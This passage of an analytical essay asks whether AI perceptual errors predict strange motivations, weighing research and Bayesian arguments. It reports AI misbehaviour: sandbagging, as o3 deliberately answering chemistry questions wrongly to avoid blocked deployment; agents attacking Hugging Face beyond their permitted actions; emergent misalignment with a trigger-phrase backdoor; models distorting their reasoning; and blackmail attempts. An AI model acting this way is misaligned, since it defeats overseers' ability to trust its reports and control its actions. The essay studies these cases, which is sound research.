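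The models improved most on judgements about broad categories, such as whether a dog belongs with a fish or with a chair. Before this training, they gave the most common human answer between 36% and 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Afterwards they gave it 66% to 69% of the time. People agreed with one another 62% of the time, so the models predicted the majority answer better than a typical person did. On finer distinctions within a category, the models improved to between 59% and 63%, a little below the human figure of 66%.

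One of the original models had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, it placed them near other animals. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. Its correlation with how long people took to make the broad judgements rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ordinary photographs that machines often misclassify. But nobody had designed those photographs to fool a particular network, so the result does not show that the training would have fixed the panda error. The human answers were about whole objects and contained no information about which tiny changes people fail to notice.

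Another method makes the errors themselves more human. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned programs that generate pictures from text into classifiers. They added noise to a test picture and had the program restore it once for each candidate label, using prompts such as "a bad photo of a dog". They took the label whose restoration was closest to the original as the program's answer. They compared the programs with 90 people on 17 sets of sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs.

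| Model | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen, a picture generator | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion, a picture generator | 69% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.21 |

Imagen chose shape over texture 99% of the time, slightly more often than people do, although that test has the flaws that Burgert and colleagues described. The picture generators could also restore the duck-rabbit drawing as either animal, each facing the way people see it. But people's errors were much more consistent with one another's than with Imagen's. All the generators were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated pictures, and Imagen struggled when only the fine detail of a picture remained.

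Human data and human judgements have therefore brought machine vision closer to human vision, mostly for objects and broad categories. Leading models still fail on images altered to fool them and on some colour-counting tasks. More human-like representations may not fix such errors by themselves. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of the field, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, that more human-like representations do not always lead to more human-like behaviour.

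### How a model of human text could acquire human motives

Two systems could agree completely about what is in a picture and still act on it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* describes language models as sharing much of their representation of an input while differing in how they reason from it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found some convergence in how representations affect output. The researchers took the internal direction that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a certain word, rotated it into a model that reads pictures, and changed which object that model reported. But this result concerns what a model calls an object, and two agents that both call something a coin can differ in whether they want it.

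Imitating human data may close the motivational gap because a language model learns human concepts before it is trained to pursue goals. The agent in the coin game had to learn its categories and its goal together, from reward alone. By the end of pretraining, a language model can already predict how people talk about theft, promises and kindness. Later training only has to select among concepts the model already has, which should take far less data than building them from rewards. Consistent with this, the chatbots that Wynn and colleagues tested needed few ratings to play the morality game well.

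In February 2026 Anthropic set out such a view, which it called the persona selection model. A persona is a character, with recognisable traits, that a language model produces in its outputs. Text has many authors and fictional characters, so a model has to learn to produce many personas to predict it. According to Anthropic, later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each answer that the training reinforces acts as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, so reinforcing one trait tends to produce others that go with it in people.

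If this is right, observers can predict an assistant's behaviour in a new situation by asking what such a character would do. Its motives would be familiar, though possibly bad. The data would matter more than the network's design. A model of the same design trained only on the writings of an alien species might be as good at chemistry, but it could not predict how a person would answer a moral dilemma, so developers would have no human character to select.

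Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, goes further and claims that language models are human-like throughout, including in their biases and limitations. A network trained on another network's outputs acquires much of how that network works. Since brains produce human text, he regards training on that text as a way of copying them. He adds that physics allows only a narrow range of efficient solutions, which both brains and networks tend to find.

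One critic replied by imagining a program with unlimited computing power that predicts perfectly. It would learn from the same data with the same objective, yet work nothing like a person. Similar data and objectives therefore cannot establish by themselves that two minds work alike, so their internal concepts have to be compared. Neuroscientists have started to do this by using language models' internal activations to predict activity in the brain's language areas. But people's motives do not seem to come from those areas, and tests of the Platonic hypothesis suggest that even AI models share mostly coarse structure with each other.

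In the same exchange, Cannell distinguished the two gaps by noting that two ideal agents could have the same model of the world but different rewards, and might end up trying to kill each other. He does not think that human-like representations guarantee good motives, since people have them and still fight. He claims only that text contains plans and value judgements, so a model can learn these too, and developers can influence them by choosing the data. That seems plausible, but it only makes human motives available to a model and doesn't determine which motives will control its actions.

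### Predicting people and being like them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky challenged the idea that models copy people, arguing that predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "8,633 = 89 × 97" and thousands like it. Its author could pick two prime numbers and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Scientists can report the result of an experiment, while the model has to work out what the result probably was. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do, because their task is different from being a person, and harder.

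The first part of the argument is correct and counts against Cannell's strongest claim, but it is much weaker evidence about motives. In ordinary pretraining the text is fixed, so a model's guess cannot affect what comes next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model only to make its guesses more accurate. There is therefore little reason to expect pretraining alone to produce a goal of any kind. A model might also predict a person's aims very accurately by a method no person would use, just as the network that added with trigonometry got the correct answers.

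People who discuss this often go from claims about strange thinking to claims about strange motivations without noticing. *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?*, a LessWrong discussion, refers to the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The person who started it wanted evidence that a model's real motivation or reasoning is inhuman even though its output looks human. Some participants mentioned that models predict the next token far better than people do. Another suspected that models' arithmetic mistakes would not look like those of a child at any age, since a child who can add three-digit numbers can usually add five-digit numbers too.

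Others replied that much of the trouble with arithmetic comes from the way tokenisers split up numbers, and that being better at a task does not show that a system has different goals. One participant noticed that people sometimes use "shoggoth" to mean that models think differently from people and sometimes to mean that they are psychopathic. The examples in the discussion support the first meaning better than the second.

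Yudkowsky also compares a language model to an actress who plays many characters and is unlike any of them. The comparison works well for the model's internal computation. An actress can play a drunk convincingly while sober, and a model that predicts both sides of a quarrel must track things that neither speaker knows. But a pretrained model has no life outside its predictions to give it motives, as an actress does when she needs to pay the rent. A private goal would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from later reinforcement learning.

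Researchers could test the two views by having a model play a nurse, a pirate and a bored teenager, and checking whether it steers towards the same odd outcome in every role. If it did, the preference would belong to the actress. If the model's preferences changed with the role, the persona would explain them better. Trhlik and colleagues ran a similar test, varying the type of document instead of the character, and found that the broad order of a model's preferences stayed stable across writing tasks.

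Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, makes a different argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). A pretrained model learns to predict the next word and then outputs its prediction, so what it has observed turns directly into what it does. People can predict words without saying them, as when a diner knows exactly what the waiter is about to say. They imitate others when they want to, often out of admiration, and that wish depends on social drives. Imitation can therefore give a model much of a decent person's behaviour without the drives that produce it in people.

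Byrnes doubts that imitation can also supply the ability to keep working out new things far beyond what people have written. He expects a system with that ability to learn and plan in pursuit of rewards, as brains do, and to have whatever motives those rewards produced. He thinks it would be ruthless without something like human social drives.

This is a good reason not to assume that every later system will behave like today's chatbots. But the argument depends on a prediction about how developers will build those systems, and so far leading developers have combined imitation with reinforcement learning. A ruthless system could also have an ordinary goal.

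### When narrow training changes the whole character

Some of the best evidence about personas comes from an experiment with insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions. The further-trained model said that AI should enslave humanity, chose Nazi leaders as dinner guests, and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills.

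For comparison, the researchers trained one copy on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a computer security class. Both copies almost never gave such answers. The flawed code alone can't have caused the change, because the class examples contained it too. The difference was that the assistant deceived the user in the original examples but not in the class examples.

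The persona selection model explains this well. Somebody who secretly puts flaws in other people's software is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training makes a malicious character more likely. Researchers at OpenAI found further support in 2025. They identified a pattern of internal activity in models that had become misaligned in this way, and the same pattern was strong when a model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Models behaved worse when the researchers strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the misalignment.

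The motives in the answers look human, or at least like those of fictional villains, but the model didn't acquire them the way a person would. A programmer who spent a month writing insecure code would not normally start to admire Nazis. A person has a settled character, and one bad habit changes only part of it, whereas the model seems to have revised its estimate of which character it was supposed to be. It also gave acceptable answers about four times out of five, so its new motives were not very stable.

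The experiment is less reassuring about inscrutable motives. Another copy learned to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. It misbehaved on unrelated questions about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen an ordinary assistant. The original result also surprised many researchers, although it was easy to explain afterwards.

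### What later reinforcement learning does

Developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning on hard tasks, such as fixing software. If the assistant's good motives come from a persona, they have to persist through this training.

Pachocki doubts that they reliably do. He describes two practical ways of training a model to behave well. In the first, another model usually scores its actions against a written set of principles during reinforcement learning. This can work very well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covers. His example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were not allowed and went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. A person with scruples about manipulating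 people would probably have had some about those other actions too, so the agents' scruples look more like separate rules than like the traits of one character.

The second way relies on what a model learned in pretraining, for instance by focusing it on a well-behaved persona. Pachocki objects that this is not robust to further optimisation. If developers take a model whose thoughts seem aligned and train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

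He gives no rates, and one probable example from a competitor is weak evidence, though he can see results at OpenAI that outsiders cannot. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models have not simply become worse. The mechanism is easy to believe, because the reward depends on achieving the objective, and a sincere scruple that prevents success therefore lowers the reward.

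People reason this way too. An accountant who needs good figures may persuade himself that a doubtful payment counts as income, even though he still knows what honesty is. A model that reasoned like him would keep its human concepts, but they would no longer control its actions, so the motivational gap would widen without any change in the perceptual gap. The resulting goal would often be ordinary, such as finishing the task. It could be strange if the reward happened to favour a feature that people don't notice, as it did for the agents that followed a colour channel, but nobody has shown this in a leading language model.

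Reinforcement learning has visibly changed how models reason. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published reasoning text from OpenAI's model o3. The text repeatedly uses words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "watchers" where no English speaker would, and some passages are hard to follow. A reader could easily take this for the private language of an alien mind.

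The way OpenAI trains these models suggests a simpler cause for the odd wording. Pachocki explains that the company scores the outcome of the reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. For the same reason, the model has little incentive to write clearly, and an odd word that doesn't harm the result can become a habit. The motives in the same material were often easy to understand, even if the wording was bizarre. In one test, o3 worked out that a high score in chemistry might prevent its deployment and deliberately got some answers wrong.

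The wording still matters for the legibility route, because developers read a model's reasoning text to discover what it is trying to do. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this text less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing down any reasoning. A model could therefore have a familiar motive that people fail to detect.

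The table separates what researchers have measured at each stage of training from what remains conjecture.

| Training stage | Perceptual gap | Motivational gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Measured: agreement with vision models on broad categories, much less on fine visual structure | Conjecture: the model learns many human characters and has no goal of its own |
| Pretraining on pictures with text | Measured: errors somewhat closer to people's in some models, with clear failures on rotated and deliberately altered pictures | Conjecture: little direct effect |
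| Training on human similarity judgements | Measured: near or above human agreement when choosing the odd one out | Conjecture: large models would extend human ratings to new cases more as people do; measured only in simple learners |
| Training a persona | Conjecture: little effect | Measured: a narrow lesson can change behaviour broadly, in ways that resemble a human character. Conjecture: the persona accounts for all of the model's motives |
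| Reinforcement learning on hard tasks | Conjecture: little effect on how the model sees, unless the reward depends on it | Measured: strange wording, and deliberate underperformance in some tests. Conjecture: with enough of this training, the persona stops controlling what the model does |

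## How much a perceptual error should change one's estimate

A perceptual error can be real but very weak evidence about a future AI's motivations. Probability theory provides a way to calculate how much an observation should change someone's estimate. Nobody has measured the probabilities this calculation needs, so the ones used here are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

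Let S be the claim that a general AI built by methods like today's will have a strange motivation. A person's prior is the probability they give S before seeing some piece of evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. As Downey explains in *Absence of Evidence*, an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more likely:

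likelihood ratio = P(evidence if S is true) / P(evidence if S is false)

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of S are the probability that S is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 30% gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

Suppose 1,000 AI projects each end in a general AI, and 300 of those AIs have a strange motivation. Suppose also that earlier models made non-human perceptual errors in 98% of those 300 projects and in 90% of the other 700. The errors would then appear in 294 projects that end in a strange motivation and 630 that don't, for a total of 924. Seeing such errors in a project should therefore raise the estimated chance that it ends in a strange motivation from 30% to 294/924, or about 32%.

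The 90% figure keeps the change small. Even if all 300 projects had shown the errors, the estimate would have reached only 32.3%. If only half of the other 700 had shown them, it would have reached about 46%. The panda error is therefore strong evidence only if systems on their way to ordinary motives seldom make such errors. That is hard to believe, because classifiers with no motives make them, and so do chatbots whose visible motives are mostly familiar.

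Finding no errors would have changed the estimate more. Only 76 projects have none, and six of those end in a strange motivation, so the estimate would have fallen to about 8%. The Alignment Forum's entry on "conservation of expected evidence" describes this pattern, in which a small chance of strong evidence in one direction balances a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

The result also depends on what counts as strange. Carlsmith calls a motivation human-like if it is built from human-like concepts, so an AI that maximised paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have a human-like motivation. Under the definition used here, that motivation is strange. Two people who agree about every fact could therefore start from different priors because they mean different things by "strange".

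### Stronger evidence and failed searches

Some of the colour-channel agents pursued a non-human cue after researchers had separated it from the intended one. Such an agent is better evidence because it has a goal. Suppose researchers would find one 60% of the time if S is true and 20% of the time if S is false. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the estimate from 30% to about 56%.

Researchers then look for strange goals in more capable systems and find none. *Absence of Evidence is Evidence of Absence* (2005) works through this kind of case. If p is the current probability of S, q the chance that the search finds something when S is true, and q′ the chance that it does so when S is false, then after a failed search

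posterior = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − q′)]

With q at 40% and q′ at 10%, the search fails 60% of the time if S is true and 90% of the time if it is false. A failed search therefore lowers the estimate from 56% to about 46%. A poor search should lower it less. If researchers offered models only outcomes that people had thought to describe, q might be just 15%, and the estimate would fall only to about 55%.

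The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

| Prior | After a perceptual error only | After a goal that follows a non-human cue | After that goal and a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 18% |
| 30% | 32% | 56% | 46% |
| 60% | 62% | 82% | 75% |

The last two columns leave out the perceptual error because the two kinds of evidence overlap. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if, once we know whether S is true, one observation does not make the other more likely. The colour-channel agents do not meet this condition. Someone who already knows that a system receives colour as three separate grids should be less surprised when its goal follows one of them, whatever a general AI turns out to want. If that knowledge raises the 20% to 40%, the two observations together bring the estimate to 41%, whereas treating them as independent would give 58%.

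Counting the same mistake repeatedly can make weak evidence look strong. Ten misled classifiers, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.90, would raise the estimate from 30% to 50% if their errors were independent. But image networks share many of their errors, so the tenth classifier adds very little evidence.

### Whether friendly behaviour counts

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count the evidence for their worry but not the evidence against it. For example, they learn from the behaviour of Sydney, the Bing chatbot that told a reporter he was the only person it had ever loved, but not from the lack of more such incidents. Carlsmith leaves open how much anyone should learn from either.

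Yudkowsky himself has argued against this kind of reasoning. In an essay on Read the Sequences, he describes the witch trials, in which a woman who fled was judged guilty, and so was one who stayed, on the grounds that the devil had prevented her from leaving.

Suppose that in some new kind of situation, a model behaves badly 10% of the time if S is true and 5% of the time if S is false. One bad act raises the estimated probability of S from 30% to 46%. One good act, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.95, lowers it from 30% to about 29%. About 13 independent good acts would cancel one bad one.

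Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online supplement, that friendliness means little in a model trained to be friendly. In the calculation, such training makes both kinds of system behave well nearly all the time. If the rates of bad behaviour fall to 0.1% and 0.05%, a bad act still has a likelihood ratio of 2, but it takes nearly 1,400 good acts to cancel it.

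Yudkowsky and Soares can be right that each friendly answer means little even if Carlsmith is right that friendly answers count as evidence. There are many such answers, but they are far from independent because the same training produced them all. A million polite replies to ordinary requests may be no stronger evidence than a few good decisions in unfamiliar situations.

If the ratio for good behaviour is exactly 1, the ratio for bad behaviour must also be 1, because two kinds of system that behave well equally often also behave badly equally often. A bad act is then no evidence either. One reader of Carlsmith's essay accepted something close to this on Yudkowsky and Soares's behalf, writing that the two were already pessimistic and that the bad cases hadn't made them much more so. The reader also expected an AI that only wanted reward to work well for as long as it could not escape control.

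That position is consistent, but it means the incidents in the supplement can only illustrate the theory. The supplement seems to treat them as more than illustrations, since it presents them as evidence for alien drives. Barnett and colleagues' charge that the theory is unfalsifiable can be put in the same terms. If a theory makes every observation as likely as its rival does, every likelihood ratio is 1 and no observation can count for or against it.

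The supplement's suggestion to look at edge cases is a better answer, because a helpful AI and one with odd drives would act alike in typical cases. But good behaviour in edge cases must then count as evidence too. Soares gave another reason for caution on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that an AI that mostly does what people want now might not do so if it became more capable. This brings the ratio closer to 1 for any claim about a general AI, and it should do so for today's bad behaviour as well as the good.

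### Common mistakes

A gap in ability is easy to mistake for a motive. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes among its examples of inhuman psychology that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. The model had an ordinary aim, protecting people, but was bad at achieving it.

Some cases are harder to classify. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others. When the dilemmas were written as text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose. When the same dilemmas were shown as images, this sensitivity often weakened, and one model chose to act almost every time. The models could read the text in the images almost perfectly, so they had not simply misread the question. But a preference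 that disappears when the format changes is unlikely to be a lasting motivation.

Another mistake is to treat harmful behaviour as alien. Suppose there is a 50% chance of seeing a model attempt blackmail if AI systems have alien drives, and a 5% chance if it is easy to make them nice. Blackmail then favours alien drives by a likelihood ratio of 10. But if the chance is also 50% when systems have flawed, human-like drives, the ratio between those two theories is 1, and blackmail is not evidence for either over the other. The supplement compares alien drives with niceness, while Barnett and colleagues compare them with human drives, which is partly why one side finds the same incidents convincing and the other doesn't.

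A single striking example can also mislead, because somebody usually went looking for it. Suppose an AI with ordinary motives gives a bizarre reply once in 100,000 conversations, and an AI with strange motives does so twice as often. A bizarre reply in a randomly chosen conversation then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of strange motives. But if people search a million conversations and publish the oddest reply, they will find a bizarre one at least 99.995% of the time with either AI, so the ratio is practically 1. The same applies to prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety rules, since skilled users often find one within hours of a model's release.

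Finally, people generalise from classifiers, which have no goals. Any system built similarly will probably misread altered pictures too, whatever its goals, so both probabilities in the ratio are close to 100%.

### The missing study

Researchers could test directly whether odd perception and odd motives go together by training many models of the same design and varying how the vision component learns. For example, it could learn from ordinary photographs, from pictures with painted textures, or from human judgements about which object is the odd one out. Before giving the models any goals, the researchers would use several measures of how human-like each model's perception is, since these measures often disagree.

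Every model would then get the same value training, such as the same human ratings of actions shown in pictures. To hold capability fixed, the researchers would choose models with equal accuracy on ordinary pictures and stop training them at the same score. They would then test the models' motives in new situations where cues that coincided in training no longer do, and check whether a model still pursues an odd cue when doing so requires giving something up.

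The number of models required depends on the size of the correlation, r, between human-like perception and ordinary motives. A standard approximation is

n ≈ 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]²

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real correlation of that size four times out of five. A correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models, 0.3 about 85, and 0.1 about 780. These have to be separately trained models, because near copies would add little.

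Each of the three routes from perception to motivation predicts a different result.

- The content route predicts strange goals mainly where a goal depends on a category the model perceives oddly. Correcting the category should also correct the goal.
- The legibility route allows the goals to be ordinary. It predicts that people who have watched a model will be worse at forecasting its choices if its perception is less human-like.
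- The shared-cause route needs a second group of models. In the main group, researchers set perception separately from value training, so no common cause can produce a correlation. In the second group, a single training process would shape both, and the researchers would vary how many situations it covered. If odd perception and odd goals went together only in this group, that would favour a shared cause.

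If the main group showed no correlation in 29 models, a weaker link could still exist, but a strong one would be unlikely.

No published study seems to combine all these steps, though some research on robots includes some of them. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots in the same way with 15 different vision models. The robots learned ten tasks, such as opening a microwave, and then had to do them with changed lighting, new textures or distracting objects nearby. A human-like preference for shape over texture correlated with success among networks of an older design, but hardly at all among newer vision transformers. Both results are uncertain because only ten of the 15 models had a shape score.

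Burns and colleagues measured whether the robots succeeded but did not measure what they were pursuing. A robot that fumbles and one that skilfully picks up the wrong object both count as failures, although only the second might have the wrong goal. Sorting the failures this way would bring the experiment much closer to the missing study.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) compared six ways of encoding pictures when training a robot. Average success rates under changed conditions ranged from 60.0% to 76.2%. One encoding worked best with a noisy camera and rearranged objects, and another with new lighting and backgrounds. The choice of encoding can affect which new situations a robot handles well, but the comparison did not measure human-likeness or goals.

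The closest work on language models is Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). They trained copies of four base models to follow one value each, and measured how this changed the copies' support for other values in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflicted. Their score is the share of the remaining gap to 100% support that training closes. For example, if a model supports honesty in 60% of conflicts, and training it on kindness raises this to 70%, the score is 0.25.

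Liu and colleagues tried to predict these side effects by comparing the model's internal activity when it acted on each value. The best of these methods gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. This gives the legibility route some support, since knowing what two values mean apparently helps little in predicting how training on one will affect the other. But a program compared the descriptions, and people might have made better predictions from them.

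The study varied the models' values but not their perception, and its four base models are far too few to test whether strange perceptual errors predict strange motivations. The base models were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their internal maps of the values. Researchers could run this test by applying the same single-value training to models with a wide range of vision components. They would have to add options that no list of human values contains, because otherwise the test could not detect a strange motivation.
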